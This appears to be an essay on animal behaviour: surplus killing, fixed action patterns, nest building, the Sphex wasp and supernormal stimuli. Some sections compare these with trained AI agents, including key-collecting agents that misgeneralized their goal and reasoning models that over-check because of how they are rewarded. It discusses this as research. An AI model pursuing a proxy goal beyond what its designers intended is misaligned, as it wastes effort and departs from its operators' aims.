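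Cats don't seem to be after activity for its own sake either. Rats, pigs, chickens and grizzly bears will work for food while similar food lies free beside them, which researchers call *contrafreeloading*. One proposed explanation is that the animal learns where it can find food by working. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, tested 17 pet cats in their homes, giving each about ten chances to eat from an open tray or scoop food out of a puzzle. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. Adamec's cats were different animals and lived in a laboratory, but together the two studies suggest that a cat leaves its dinner because of something about the rat, since it will hardly work for food when it can eat freely.

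### Separate controls in the brain

If an animal can kill without eating, different parts of its brain might control killing and eating. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence, which comes mostly from mice. Many of the experiments use *optogenetics*, in which researchers make selected neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off with a light source in the brain.

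Hunting and feeding share a good deal of brain circuitry. Stimulating neurons in any of three deep brain regions (the central amygdala, the lateral hypothalamus or the zona incerta) makes mice attack prey, and all three also contain neurons that promote eating. Hunger can affect hunting through this overlap. Ghrelin, a gut hormone that signals hunger, activates neurons in the zona incerta, which would fit Biben's finding that hungry cats are more likely to kill.

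Other connections serve hunting alone. Stimulating a pathway from the zona incerta to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that organises the steps of a hunt, makes mice hunt but not eat. Stimulating a different pathway, from the zona incerta to the thalamus, makes them binge on fatty food. The separation is clearest in a pathway from the medial preoptic area, in the hypothalamus, to the periaqueductal grey. Switching it on makes mice kill crickets without eating them and chase moving objects that are not prey. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this behaviour has little to do with hunger and may be an extension of the way mice investigate things.

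Even the steps of a hunt have partly separate controls. Seven groups of neurons in the periaqueductal grey become active in sequence as a mouse hunts. When researchers destroyed the neurons that feed into this region from the lateral hypothalamus, only the group active during the attack weakened. Destroying those from the central amygdala mainly affected the groups for chasing and attacking, and destroying those from the zona incerta weakened all seven. A signal that ends eating could therefore leave the attack intact.

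Mice also poke their noses into a hole more often when doing so activates the hunting neurons of the zona incerta, and they prefer the side of a cage where these neurons are activated. The activity is therefore rewarding even when no meal follows, and this reward can keep a mouse hunting independently of food.

Switching on a large population of neurons at once is a crude method, and stimulating the three shared regions also makes mice gnaw when there is no food, so part of an apparent attack may be only jaw movement. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking whether mice eat the prey after an artificially triggered hunt and whether the same stimulation also draws them to ordinary food pellets. None of these experiments recorded brain activity from a fox in a gull colony, but they show that a mammal's brain can produce killing without eating, so there is less need to look for an unseen feeding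 benefit in every kill.

### Reasons to kill and leave

Sometimes, though, the predator eats its kill later. Many predators *cache* food, burying or hiding it for later use. *Prey Hoisting Frequency by Leopards (Panthera pardus) is Associated With Kleptoparasitism* describes caching as a way to save energy from a brief surplus of food for later. Stuart notes that leopards normally store their kills and return to them even when they have gone putrid, but that hunting by people often disrupts this. One reader told Wildlife Online about a fox that killed six hens during the floods of July 2007. The owner, whose kitchen was flooding, left the bodies where they were, and by the next day they had all gone. Nobody saw what took them, but an owner who clears the bodies away at dawn can't find out whether the fox would have come back for them.

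A fox that leaves its prey uneaten may also be killing to feed others. In *Fishing behavior in the red fox*, Tobajas and Díaz-Ruiz (2022) describe watching a male fox at a Spanish reservoir jump into the shallows after spawning carp. In about an hour and a half it caught ten carp in twelve attempts, each weighing around a kilogram. It carried them 20 to 30 metres from the water, where it left, hid or buried them, and it ate no substantial part of any. This looked like surplus killing until a female appeared after 52 minutes and carried one of the larger carp into the scrub. The male didn't interfere. It was the breeding season, when females and pups depend on the male for food. Tobajas and Díaz-Ruiz conclude that the fox was probably storing food for a family, though they never saw any pups.

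The male also seemed to be nibbling at something, possibly the female carp's eggs, but the observers had no clear view. If it was eating the eggs, it was doing what brown bears and wolves do when salmon are plentiful, which is to take the best parts and discard the rest. An animal with more fish than it can eat gains more from the richest part of a new one than from finishing the last.

Kruuk's definition excludes any kill from which the animal eats even one mouthful, including some that are harder to explain. *Corkscrew Seals*, a study of mysterious wounds on dead seals, describes a male grey seal that killed pups, fed briefly on each and did not come back for more. The study doesn't explain why he ate so little. It reports that in most other species, surplus killing came with signs that the animal meant to eat the prey later or was gaining experience as a hunter. Practice is a plausible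 explanation for an animal that is still improving, such as the house mice that became ten times faster at catching crickets, but less so for an adult fox killing its hundredth gull.

None of this explains Ravenglass or Patagonia well. The foxes at Ravenglass buried eggs, so they knew how to cache, yet they left nearly all the gulls. Perhaps there were too many to handle in one night. Wildlife Online also suggests that such abundance might have impaired the caching response, but no one has tested either idea. In Patagonia, surveys on 22, 24 and 28 January found more deaths on the same islet each time, so whatever was killing the penguins kept killing more even though it had hardly eaten any of those already dead.

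Such killing may be adaptive in general even if these particular carcasses are never eaten. Adamec suggested that because prey is hard for cats to catch in the wild, killing before eating may help them by allowing several kills when they get the chance. *TNR and conservation on a university campus*, a paper about managing free-roaming cats, likewise describes killing on a full stomach as a rule that can raise fitness in some circumstances, perhaps as insurance for the future.

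A rough calculation shows how little use such a rule may need. Suppose that one more kill costs the predator c in effort and risk, and that with probability p the carcass will later provide a meal worth b. The extra kill pays on average if

p · b > c

The foxes at Ravenglass buried fewer than one gull in 20. If they had buried exactly one in 20 and later eaten every buried gull but no others, p would be 0.05, and a meal would have to be worth more than 20 times the effort of killing another bird. That could be true for a gull that sits still in the dark while a fox walks up to it. But nobody has measured b or c, so we can't tell from the inequality whether the foxes gained anything.

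Tinbergen's argument instead concerns the drawbacks of having a stop rule at all. If any check on the urge to kill sometimes makes a fox hesitate when it should pounce, the fox loses meals on the many ordinary nights when it gets only one chance. An unchecked urge could then benefit the fox overall, even if every gull it killed on the dark nights rotted. This seems the most likely explanation for Ravenglass, but it assumes that a check causes hesitation. That assumption is questionable because omnivorous rodents catch insects well enough and still stop.

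If Tinbergen was right, a single kill can be useless while the tendency to kill remains useful. The drive has then lost its purpose only for a night, in a place where the usual limit on killing has disappeared. This is a much weaker decoupling of drive from purpose than a permanent one.

### A surplus killer without a brain

*Cordylophora caspia* is a hydrozoan, a relative of the jellyfish that grows in colonies and has no brain. Nandini, Sarma and Dumont (2026), in *Effect of salinity on the feeding behavior of Cordylophora caspia*, put single specimens into small containers of salt water with live prey and counted the survivors after two hours. More than 80% of the copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, were dead regardless of how many there were at the start, compared with fewer than 40% of the rotifers, which are smaller. A hydrozoan could handle only two or three prey at a time, while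 another three or four dead copepods lay around it.

Nandini and colleagues call this surplus killing, although they assume that the animal would eventually have eaten what it killed. The label is therefore premature under Kruuk's definition. Even if the prey had gone uneaten, we could infer little about motivation from the result, because stinging tentacles can kill whatever bumps into them.

Uneaten prey is therefore not enough to show a drive. Better evidence is what an animal gives up or goes through to reach its prey. Adamec's cats, after a two-day fast, interrupted a meal and jumped down from a shelf to reach prey. The evidence for the pumas is tracks across the sand at low tide, which show that a puma went to the islet but not why.

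### Ten keys and three chests

In the closest experiment on trained agents, Langosco and colleagues placed agents in mazes with keys and chests. The agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for picking up keys. Keys were scarce and chests plentiful in the training mazes, and the reverse was true in the test mazes. In the test mazes, the agents kept collecting keys even when they already had more than they could use. The experiment is now several years old and used small networks that learned one game from scratch.

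An agent that picks up k keys in a maze with C chests can open at most min(k, C) chests, whichever is smaller. Suppose a training maze has three keys and ten chests, and a test maze has ten keys and three chests. The table compares an agent that takes every key with one that stops when it has a key for every chest.

| Maze | What the agent does | Keys taken | Chests opened | Useless keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
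| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | Takes every key | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | Stops when it has enough | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | Takes every key | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | Stops when it has enough | 3 | 3 | 0 |

While keys are scarce, every key opens a chest, so an agent with a rule for when to stop collecting never uses it. Training therefore doesn't favour either that agent or one without the rule, as with the coin and the exit. In the test maze, the two agents first behave differently at the fourth key, because that key and the six after it are worth nothing.

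How much reward the agent loses by collecting useless keys depends on how much delay matters. With unlimited time and no penalty for delay, it would eventually open its three chests and lose nothing. But later rewards usually count for less in training. Suppose each move of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, and each of the seven useless keys takes ten moves to fetch. An agent that fetches them all before opening any chest delays its rewards by 70 moves. Since 0.99 to the power of 70 is about 0.49, it loses about half the value of its chests. If the episode ends before it reaches the chests, it gets no reward from them.

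Abdel Sadek and colleagues later showed, on a version of this task, that agents can learn when to stop. Standard training worked once chests were scarce in about a tenth of the mazes. Training with an adversary that had access to the best possible score for every maze required far fewer such mazes.

The key collector resembles the fox in the henhouse in that the surroundings once stopped the behaviour. Hens in the open scatter, and a training maze runs out of keys. When people put up a fence or add keys, they remove that limit, which shows that the animal or agent had no adequate limit of its own.

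Foxes and the agent lack a stop rule for different reasons, though. Foxes have presumably always met with occasional gluts of prey, so selection had some chance to favour restraint. Its failure to do so suggests that restraint was of little use to them, or that killing too much did them little harm. The agent's behaviour doesn't support a similar conclusion, because the missing rule reflects only its designers' choice of training mazes, few or none of which rewarded stopping.

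Hunger also fades as an animal eats. It only partly controls a cat's hunting, but a full cat is less likely to kill. The agent had no similar signal that it had collected enough keys. It could have worked out when to stop from the picture of the maze, which showed the remaining chests, but training never made it worthwhile to connect the number of chests with the value of another key.

Waste is also much easier to establish for the agent than for the animal. A carp left on the shore of a reservoir may turn out to be food for a mate that arrives 52 minutes later. A spare key has no value in a maze with no chests left to open, and anyone can check this by reading the reward rule.

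## Actions that run to the end once triggered

A fox killing gulls in a colony could stop after any gull, but a greylag goose rolling an egg back into her nest has less chance to stop because she does it in a single movement lasting a few seconds. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen analysed this movement in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). It became a textbook case because the goose often completes the movement even when somebody takes the egg away halfway through.

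*Konrad Lorenz*, a page from an online psychology textbook, describes how a goose retrieves an egg that she sees outside the nest. She first looks away and looks back, then makes several short, quick head movements towards the egg before stretching out her neck as far as it will go. She puts her bill beyond the egg and draws it towards her, shifting the bill from side to side so that the egg doesn't roll away. If the egg disappears, she still draws her bill all the way back to the nest.

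The sideways shifts stop without the egg, though, because they respond to its wobbling. Lorenz and Tinbergen therefore split the act into two parts. Beer (1963), in *Ethology*, a review for students, calls these the *taxis*, which outside stimuli steer, and the *fixed action pattern*, which needs no outside cues once released. Part of the goose's movement follows the egg throughout, but she seems to lack a link between losing the egg and ending the pull.

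Being able to stop the pull when the egg is lost would probably have been little use to the goose's ancestors. An egg may slip out from under the bill now and then, but finishing the pull takes only a few seconds, and the goose can then start again.

*Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, offers another possible explanation for why the goose keeps pulling after the egg is gone. It simulates her as a control system, which acts to keep a sensed quantity at a set value, as a thermostat does with temperature. When the sensed quantity suddenly vanishes, the simulated movement continues, as the goose's does. Taking the egg away therefore can't show whether the goose is running off a stored movement or correcting an error she can no longer sense. Making the egg heavier might, since she would pull harder only if she were acting as a control system.

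Feedback can even cause useless movement. In the second part of *Ethology* (1964), Beer describes how von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head 180 degrees and glued it in place. A fly normally turns to follow stripes that move past it, but does not react when its own walking makes the stripes seem to move. Von Holst proposed that its nervous system compares what it sees with what the movement should produce, and corrects any mismatch. With the head reversed, each correction made the mismatch worse, and the fly spun in small circles until exhausted. An observer who saw only the spinning might have concluded that the fly was ignoring its senses.

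### Lorenz's reservoir

Lorenz wanted to explain why animals perform such acts at all, and why they respond to the same stimulus on one day and not on another. He started from Wallace Craig's division of behaviour into a flexible search and a stereotyped ending, the *consummatory act*. A hawk, for example, searches by flying over the countryside and chasing whatever prey it finds, and its consummatory act is swallowing the prey. Lorenz proposed that each consummatory act has its own internal store of energy, which fills while the animal does not perform the act and empties when it does.

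In its simplest form, the model says that an act occurs when

S ≥ T − E

where S is the strength of the outside stimulus, T is a fixed threshold and E is the energy stored so far. Just after the act, E is low and even a strong stimulus may have no effect. As E rises, weaker stimuli will do. When E reaches T, the animal needs no stimulus at all. Lorenz called the result a *vacuum activity*, and his example was a captive starling that he fed by hand. The bird went through the whole sequence of catching and eating prey with no prey present. Energy with no outlet could also "spark over" into an unrelated act, which is how Lorenz's followers explained birds that preen in the middle of a territorial fight.

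Some physiological evidence supported Lorenz. Von Holst had shown that an earthworm's isolated nerve cord keeps sending out impulses in the rhythm of crawling, and that an eel without sensation from its muscles still swims with good coordination. These results show that a nervous system can generate an organised movement by itself, but not that it stores up energy for the movement.

The model's store was its weak point. Beer recounts that neurophysiologists already knew nerve cells cannot dam up impulses as the model required. Robert Hinde added behavioural objections in a series of papers between 1956 and 1960. If one quantity controlled an act, then how often an animal performs it, how quickly it starts, how long it lasts and how hard it is to interrupt should all rise and fall together, but often they did not. A single reservoir also could not explain Hinde's results with chaffinches.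 When he repeatedly showed them something they would normally mob, their response waned, and several processes were involved. Some wore off after seconds, others after minutes or weeks, and some strengthened the response.

By 1964 many ethologists used the word *tendency* to mean only how likely an animal is to do something, judged by what it has done before. Beer complained that some of them then used the tendency to explain the behaviour from which they had inferred it. That reasoning is circular, as is inferring a drive from an act and then using the drive to explain the act.

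Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, reports that most scientists have discarded Lorenz's model, but that one of the observations behind it is still accepted. Some animals that have been prevented from doing something do more of it when they next can. Hens do this with dust-bathing, cows with lying down, and people with sleep. This *rebound* fits the idea that something accumulates, but it may be an ordinary need. A cow that has had to stand for hours is presumably tired, and lying down relieves that. Rebound alone doesn't show that an animal wants to perform an act for its own sake.

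### Nests supplied in advance

Lorenz's model predicts that an animal given the result of an act without performing it will remain as eager to act as before, because only performance empties the store of energy for that act. Several of his critics thought that many sequences end instead when the animal meets the situation it was working towards. On that view, a bird with a finished nest should stop building.

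Hughes, Duncan and Brown (1989), in *The performance of nest building by domestic hens*, tested hens with a flat surface of litter, a ready-made hollow, and a ready-made hollow with an egg in it. They recorded gathering, in which a hen draws litter towards her body with her head and beak; placing, in which she drops bits over her shoulder; and rotating, in which she crouches, turns and scrapes outwards with her feet. The ready-made hollows did not suppress any of these movements.

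Arey, Petchey and Fowler (1991), in *The preparturient behaviour of sows in enriched pens*, studied 12 sows that were about to give birth. In the last 24 hours before birth, six dug hollows in a sand floor and lined them with straw from dispensers, much as sows do outdoors. The other six received a finished nest the day before birth.

| Study | Fell with a finished nest | Stayed the same | Rose |
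|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, hens | None of the three movements | Rotating | Gathering, placing litter |
| Arey and colleagues, sows | Taking straw from dispensers | Carrying straw, pawing | Rooting, lying, total time spent nest-building |

The sows' results are the more informative of the two because part of the behaviour did respond to the finished nest. Sows that started with a finished nest took less straw, yet they spent longer on nest-building than sows that started with bare sand. With only six sows in each condition, the size of these effects is uncertain.

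The animals may not have regarded the nests as finished. *Nest site selection and nest-building behaviour in domestic fowl* (Duncan and Kite, 1989) partly answers this objection by letting hens choose. The hens preferred ready-moulded nests to nests they could mould themselves, so they did value the result, yet they performed building movements just as often in the ready-moulded nests. But most hens preferred an ordinary litter nest to a ready-moulded one, for reasons Duncan and Kite could not identify. The moulded nests evidently lacked something, and the hens may have done some of the extra building to try to supply it.

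Even so, this design tests decoupling much better than most field observations do. At Ravenglass, nobody could tell whether the foxes would later eat the gulls they had killed, and there was no second colony where foxes already had all the food they would ever need. Here the experimenters supplied the result themselves, compared the animals with others that lacked it, and counted each movement separately. The behaviour also lasts too long to be explained by momentum. The goose may finish her pull because a few seconds are too short to change course, but sows typically spend several hours on their nests, according to *Welfare of pigs on farm*, a European Food Safety Authority report.

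That report also describes sows that try to build without any nesting material, just as a finished nest does not reliably stop them from building. They root, sniff and paw at the bare floor, and sows in crates try to do the same. The pawing achieves nothing, much like the starling's hunt for absent prey.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that performing a behaviour can be rewarding in itself, so a farm cannot guarantee a hen's welfare just by giving her a finished nest. This idea is known as a *behavioural need*. Some definitions require the motivation to come from inside the animal and to accumulate. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, a paper about farmed mink, accepts the criticism that these criteria still resemble Lorenz's model. An animal could need to build a nest even if its motivation does not accumulate.

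Dawkins, by contrast, argues that animals evolved to find the usual results of a natural behaviour rewarding, more than the behaviour itself. She would settle each case by finding out what the animal will work for. Heifers, for example, learn to press a panel with their noses to get 15 minutes of lying down. The nest experiments don't meet this standard. They show that hens keep building, but a hollow full of loose litter might trigger the movements without the hen finding them rewarding. A stronger test would be to give a hen a finished nest and see whether she will work for the chance to add to it.

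### How fixed is fixed?

Finished nests show that behaviour can continue after its result is available, but not that each movement plays out unchanged once started. Lorenz's account has held up less well on this second point.

The ethologist George Barlow objected to the word "fixed" in Lorenz's term "fixed action pattern". In *How Animals Communicate*, Barlow (1977) lists what the concept implied, including that the movement looks the same every time, that it runs to completion without outside guidance once triggered, and that experience hardly affects it. He considered these good hypotheses, but thought researchers had mostly studied the first and did not know how widely any of them applied. He proposed the name *modal action pattern* for a movement that has a typical form and varies around it.

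Barlow measured the variation by dividing the standard deviation of a movement's duration by its mean. For most movements in his survey, the result was roughly 15 to 35%, so a display that lasts one second on average would typically vary by 0.15 to 0.35 seconds. He pointed out that the duck displays in an earlier study, which had seemed to confirm that displays are rigid, were so short that any variation had to be small in absolute terms. Many of his own figures pool different animals, which exaggerates the variation within each one. Some displays are close to fixed. Each *Anolis aeneus* lizard has a signature head bob whose timing varied too little to detect on the film.

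Parts of a single movement can also differ in how much they vary. When chickens peck or drink, the downstroke varies more than the upstroke. That would make sense if the bird has to aim on the way down but not on the way up, which is the same division as in the goose.

Variation can also be a sign of control. *The Judder of the Cricket* compares how crickets shudder back and forth during fights on a level surface and on a slope. Their body movements differed in ways that kept some features of the shudder constant. A fixed sequence of movements, repeated without adjusting for the slope, would not do that. Reznikova (2023), in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*, keeps both terms, and her definition of a fixed action pattern requires only that feedback has relatively little effect on it.

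Fruit flies can stop partway through laying an egg. A female first explores the surface, then bends her abdomen to it, burrows with her egg-laying organ and pushes the egg out. Cury and Axel (2023), in *Flexible neural control of transition points within the egg-laying behavioral sequence*, filmed 18 flies laying 176 eggs. The order of the steps was very regular, but the flies often went back a step. They abandoned 35% of their burrowing episodes before an egg came out, then either tried again or went exploring.

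Cury and Axel offered flies jelly of different firmness and found that they abandoned egg-laying more often when the jelly was firmer. Flies were 29% less likely to go from bending to burrowing on a firm jelly than on a softer one. In the filmed tests, burrowing was 65% less likely to lead to an egg on the firmest jelly than on the softest. Once the egg was out, the remaining steps followed with little variation.

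Then the researchers silenced the touch-sensitive neurons of the bristles at the tip of the abdomen. These flies moved from bending to burrowing on every surface tested. They kept laying many eggs on jelly too firm to bury them in, and when they burrowed at the hard wall of the chamber, they laid an egg in 15% of attempts. Normal flies hardly ever laid eggs there. The silenced flies behaved much more like Lorenz's automaton, although the experiment had only removed sensory information. An animal may look rigid because its sequence includes no check, or because the check lacks the information it needs.

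### Forty crickets, or one cricket forty times

The most famous example in this literature is a digger wasp. A female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and inspects the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket 40 times, and she never took it straight in.

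*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the history of this observation. Fabre later tested a second colony of the same species. After two or three rounds, the first wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it into the burrow, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that were fooled every time. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a wasp of a different *Sphex* species, and she also took her prey straight in after several rounds.

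A popular biology book of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells told Fabre's story and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, cited that book in his own 1963 book on the brain, where he repeated the story of the 40 rounds but left out Fabre's name and the Peckhams' result. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge, Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine, and philosophers kept citing the wasp's behavior as settled fact. Keijzer found experiments on the question from as late as 1985, and their results had never been uniform. Many wasps stop repeating after a few trials, and in some cases a wasp has practical reasons to look again.

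Fabre did observe some wasps that repeated themselves for a very long time, but even they responded to feedback. Each wasp noticed that the cricket had moved and went to fetch it, but she did not use the memory of having just inspected the burrow. Once the cricket was back at the entrance, she faced the same situation as before and inspected the burrow again. A trained agent with frozen weights and no memory has the same limitation by design. It can walk back and forth between two squares until its time runs out, even though it takes in a new picture at every step.

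Another wasp is better evidence of insensitivity. Livnat (2017), in *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, draws on G. P. Baerends's fieldwork on the sand wasp *Ammophila adriaansei*, which brings caterpillars to its larvae. The wasp first works out how much more food a nest needs. If somebody then removes the larva and the food, she still brings the amount she had settled on. She checks the nest at only one point in the sequence, and later changes don't affect what she does. Carrying caterpillars to an empty nest also takes far more effort than pulling a bill through the air. Keijzer's findings, though, are a reason not to rely heavily on one observer's account of one species.

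### Working past the answer

A *language model* writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out their working before they give a final answer. Such a model can reach the right answer early, then check it, solve the problem again by another method and check that too. This outwardly resembles the hen's behavior in the finished nest.

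A common training method can explain why a model keeps checking after it has reached the correct answer. The model answers a question many times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and every token in a response receives the same advantage, the quantity A in the formula for adjusting weights. Suppose a response reaches the correct answer after 300 tokens and spends another 700 on checks that change nothing. If a correct answer scores 1 and the model's average on that question is 0.5, then A is 0.5 for all 1,000 tokens. Training therefore makes the 700 tokens of checking more probable, along with the 300 that reached the answer.

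The reward for checking may also be justified. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and a second look corrects half of its mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. Checking then raises its success rate from 80% to 90%. If there is no penalty for length, training will favour checking every answer, including the four out of five that were already right. A length penalty would reverse this only if it exceeded 0.1 per check, the average gain from checking.

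A habit of checking may be useful overall even when a particular check is needless, just as the fox's unrestrained urge to kill may be. A needless check therefore doesn't show that the drive has outlived its purpose. If the developers wanted short answers but never penalized length, the flaw is in the reward. A stricter example of a drive that has outlived its purpose would be checking when it can't help at all.

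The finished-nest design would suit that case. An experimenter could give a model the same problems with and without the correct answer and count each kind of step in its working separately, as Hughes and colleagues counted gathering, placing and rotating. If the model derived less but checked as much, it would resemble the sows that took less straw but went on pawing. The same difficulty arises as with the nests, because the model has no guarantee that the answer it was given is right, so checking it may be sensible. A fairer test would also supply proof that the answer is correct, such as the output of a program that had verified it, and would use problems on which the model can be shown to accept such proof.

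Even a model that failed this test would differ from the goose. She apparently keeps pulling regardless of the missing egg, and Fabre's wasp didn't use the memory of her last inspection. A language model has the answer and its own earlier checks in the text it processes before each new token, and a new message from the user can change what it does next. If it continues anyway, it had the information but training had not taught it to stop there. The CoinRun agent that ran on through the end wall also received a new picture at every step. More information would not change the behavior of an animal with no check at the relevant point, but developers can address this kind of persistence in a model by penalizing length in training, or sometimes just by asking for a short answer.

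Some robots behave more like the goose. Their policies take in one camera picture and output a batch of arm movements, which the robot completes before using the next picture. If someone takes a cup away just after a batch begins, the arm keeps reaching for it until the batch ends. It can then use the next picture to change course.

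## Triggers stronger than anything in nature or training

The goose and the robot arm keep going after their trigger is gone. A drive can also miss its purpose because the wrong thing triggers it.

Animals usually respond to only a few features of what is in front of them. Ethologists call a feature that triggers an instinctive response a *sign stimulus*. A hungry herring gull chick, for instance, pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In nature the patch is always attached to a gull, so pecking at it gets the chick fed. Experimenters can present the patch without the gull, and some of their models draw more pecks than a lifelike head does. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

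### Red rods, grey eggs and brown bottles

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported the best-known case in 1950. Herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the end than at a model of a parent's head. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought this preference might be an adaptation to the angle from which a newly hatched chick sees the bill.

Earlier in the same research, Tinbergen had shown chicks cardboard heads whose yellow bills carried patches of different colours. In the data he first published, in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although biologists often cite the result as a preference for red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. Over the years, his accounts of the experiment departed further from the data. Carel ten Cate documented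 the changes using an overview of the original data that survives in Leiden. Machteld (2013), a biologist who took a doctorate under ten Cate, reproduces the abstracts of the two resulting papers.

Ten Cate and his students then ran two versions of the experiment with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it was not the favourite, because the chicks lost more interest in it than in the others. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the rest did not change. Tinbergen was therefore right that chicks preferred red, although he had never run the experiment he described.

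That replication concerns the colour of the patch, not the rod. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman tested a long, thin bill on a related species. The ordinary bill drew significantly more pecks than a rounded or a very short one, but not significantly more than the long, thin one. This is consistent with Tinbergen and Perdeck's result but doesn't establish it for a second species. Chicks also seem to respond to differences between real parents. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013) varied the size of the spot on a dummy head within the range found among wild gulls, and this alone strongly affected how intensely the chicks begged.

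Adult gulls show similar preferences for eggs. G. P. Baerends and R. H. Drent placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recorded which one the bird chose. Gulls tended to choose the larger, even when it was bigger than any egg a gull lays. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the gulls also consistently preferred the lighter of two greys, although they did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades. Studies of herring gulls and black-headed gulls also found at least one colour that was more effective than the natural one.

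The beetles that try to mate with beer bottles are more famous, but the evidence is thinner. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles in Australia mounting discarded brown "stubbies" and published their observations in 1983. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), they set four more bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed it, and one stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

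National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* adds that females are larger than males and cannot fly, so a flying male searches for something big on the ground, and a bottle is even bigger than a female. Gwynne and Rentz's trial shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating and that the males don't give up, which makes it a good example of a drive cut off from its purpose. The trial can't show whether the bottle is *supernormal*, meaning a stronger trigger than a real female, because it involved only four bottles and six beetles and did not offer the males a choice between a bottle and a female.

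### Why the strongest trigger can lie outside the natural range

Selection acts only on choices that animals actually face. If larger objects near a gull's nest are more likely to be sound eggs, a rule of "take the bigger one" serves her well. The rule needs no upper limit because gulls don't lay giant eggs, so a limit would not change how many chicks she raises. The key-collecting agents lacked a limit for the same reason.

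This explains why nothing stops the preference from continuing beyond the natural range, but not why it increases in that direction. It does so partly because animals have to tell the right object from similar wrong ones.

In a 1959 experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist use as a test case, Hanson trained pigeons to peck when a light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres but not when it had a slightly different one. Afterwards, the birds responded most strongly to a wavelength on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. Pigeons trained only with the rewarded light did not show it.

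The oldest explanation, which Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, adds two bell-shaped curves. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades on both sides. Training with the unrewarded stimulus creates a similar curve that counts against responding. If the rewarded stimulus sits at 10 on some scale and the unrewarded one at 12, and the second curve is half as tall, the response to a stimulus x might be

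f(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/18) − 0.5 · exp(−(x − 12)²/18)

| Stimulus x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.801 | 0.206 | 0.595 |
| 9 | 0.946 | 0.303 | 0.643 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 11 | 0.946 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 12 (unrewarded) | 0.801 | 0.500 | 0.301 |

Moving from 10 to 9 lowers the tendency to respond by only 0.054, because its curve is nearly flat at the top, but lowers the tendency to hold back by 0.097, because its curve is steep there. The net response therefore rises, and it peaks at about 9.04, a value for which the animal has never received a reward. If the unrewarded stimulus is far away, at 20, the peak returns to 9.98.

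The formula is only a rough model. The peak response of Hanson's pigeons shifted further the closer the two lights were, but in the formula, moving the unrewarded stimulus from 12 to 11 brings the peak slightly back, to 9.2. Ghirlanda and Enquist raise the more basic objection that subtracting one bell curve from another cannot produce a preference that keeps growing, such as rats' responses to ever louder noise after they have learned to respond to the louder of two sounds. The formula also assumes the shape of the curves, which a theory ought to explain.

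They start instead from the sense organs. A stimulus is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell, and the *overlap* of two stimuli a and b is the sum of the products:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

An animal's attraction to a new stimulus s then depends on how much more it overlaps with the positive stimulus s⁺ than with the negative one s⁻:

d(s) = s · s⁺ − s · s⁻

One of Ghirlanda and Enquist's examples is the ringed plover, a shorebird whose light brown eggs have dark brown speckles. In a 1937 experiment, plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white. Suppose one receptor looks at the shell between speckles and another at a speckle. Sand activates both at 0.5, the real egg activates them at 0.6 and 0.4, and the dummy activates them at 0.9 and 0.1. With the egg as s⁺ and the sand as s⁻, d is 0 for the sand, 0.02 for the egg and 0.08 for the dummy. The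 dummy has the highest d because it differs from sand in the same way as the egg, but by more. These invented values predict the order of preference, but not how much more strongly the bird will respond. The plover experiment didn't test other dummies, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their reading of it provisional.

The negative stimulus can also be another animal. Young zebra finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like. When males later choose a mate, they prefer a beak colour that is further from their father's than their mother's is.

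In a later review, *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Similar patterns appear in insects, fish, birds and mammals, whether the response is learned or inherited. If a change only rearranges stimulation, as a change of wavelength does, the strongest response is to a stimulus close to the familiar one, and it isn't much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. If the change adds stimulation, as an increase in brightness or loudness does, some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

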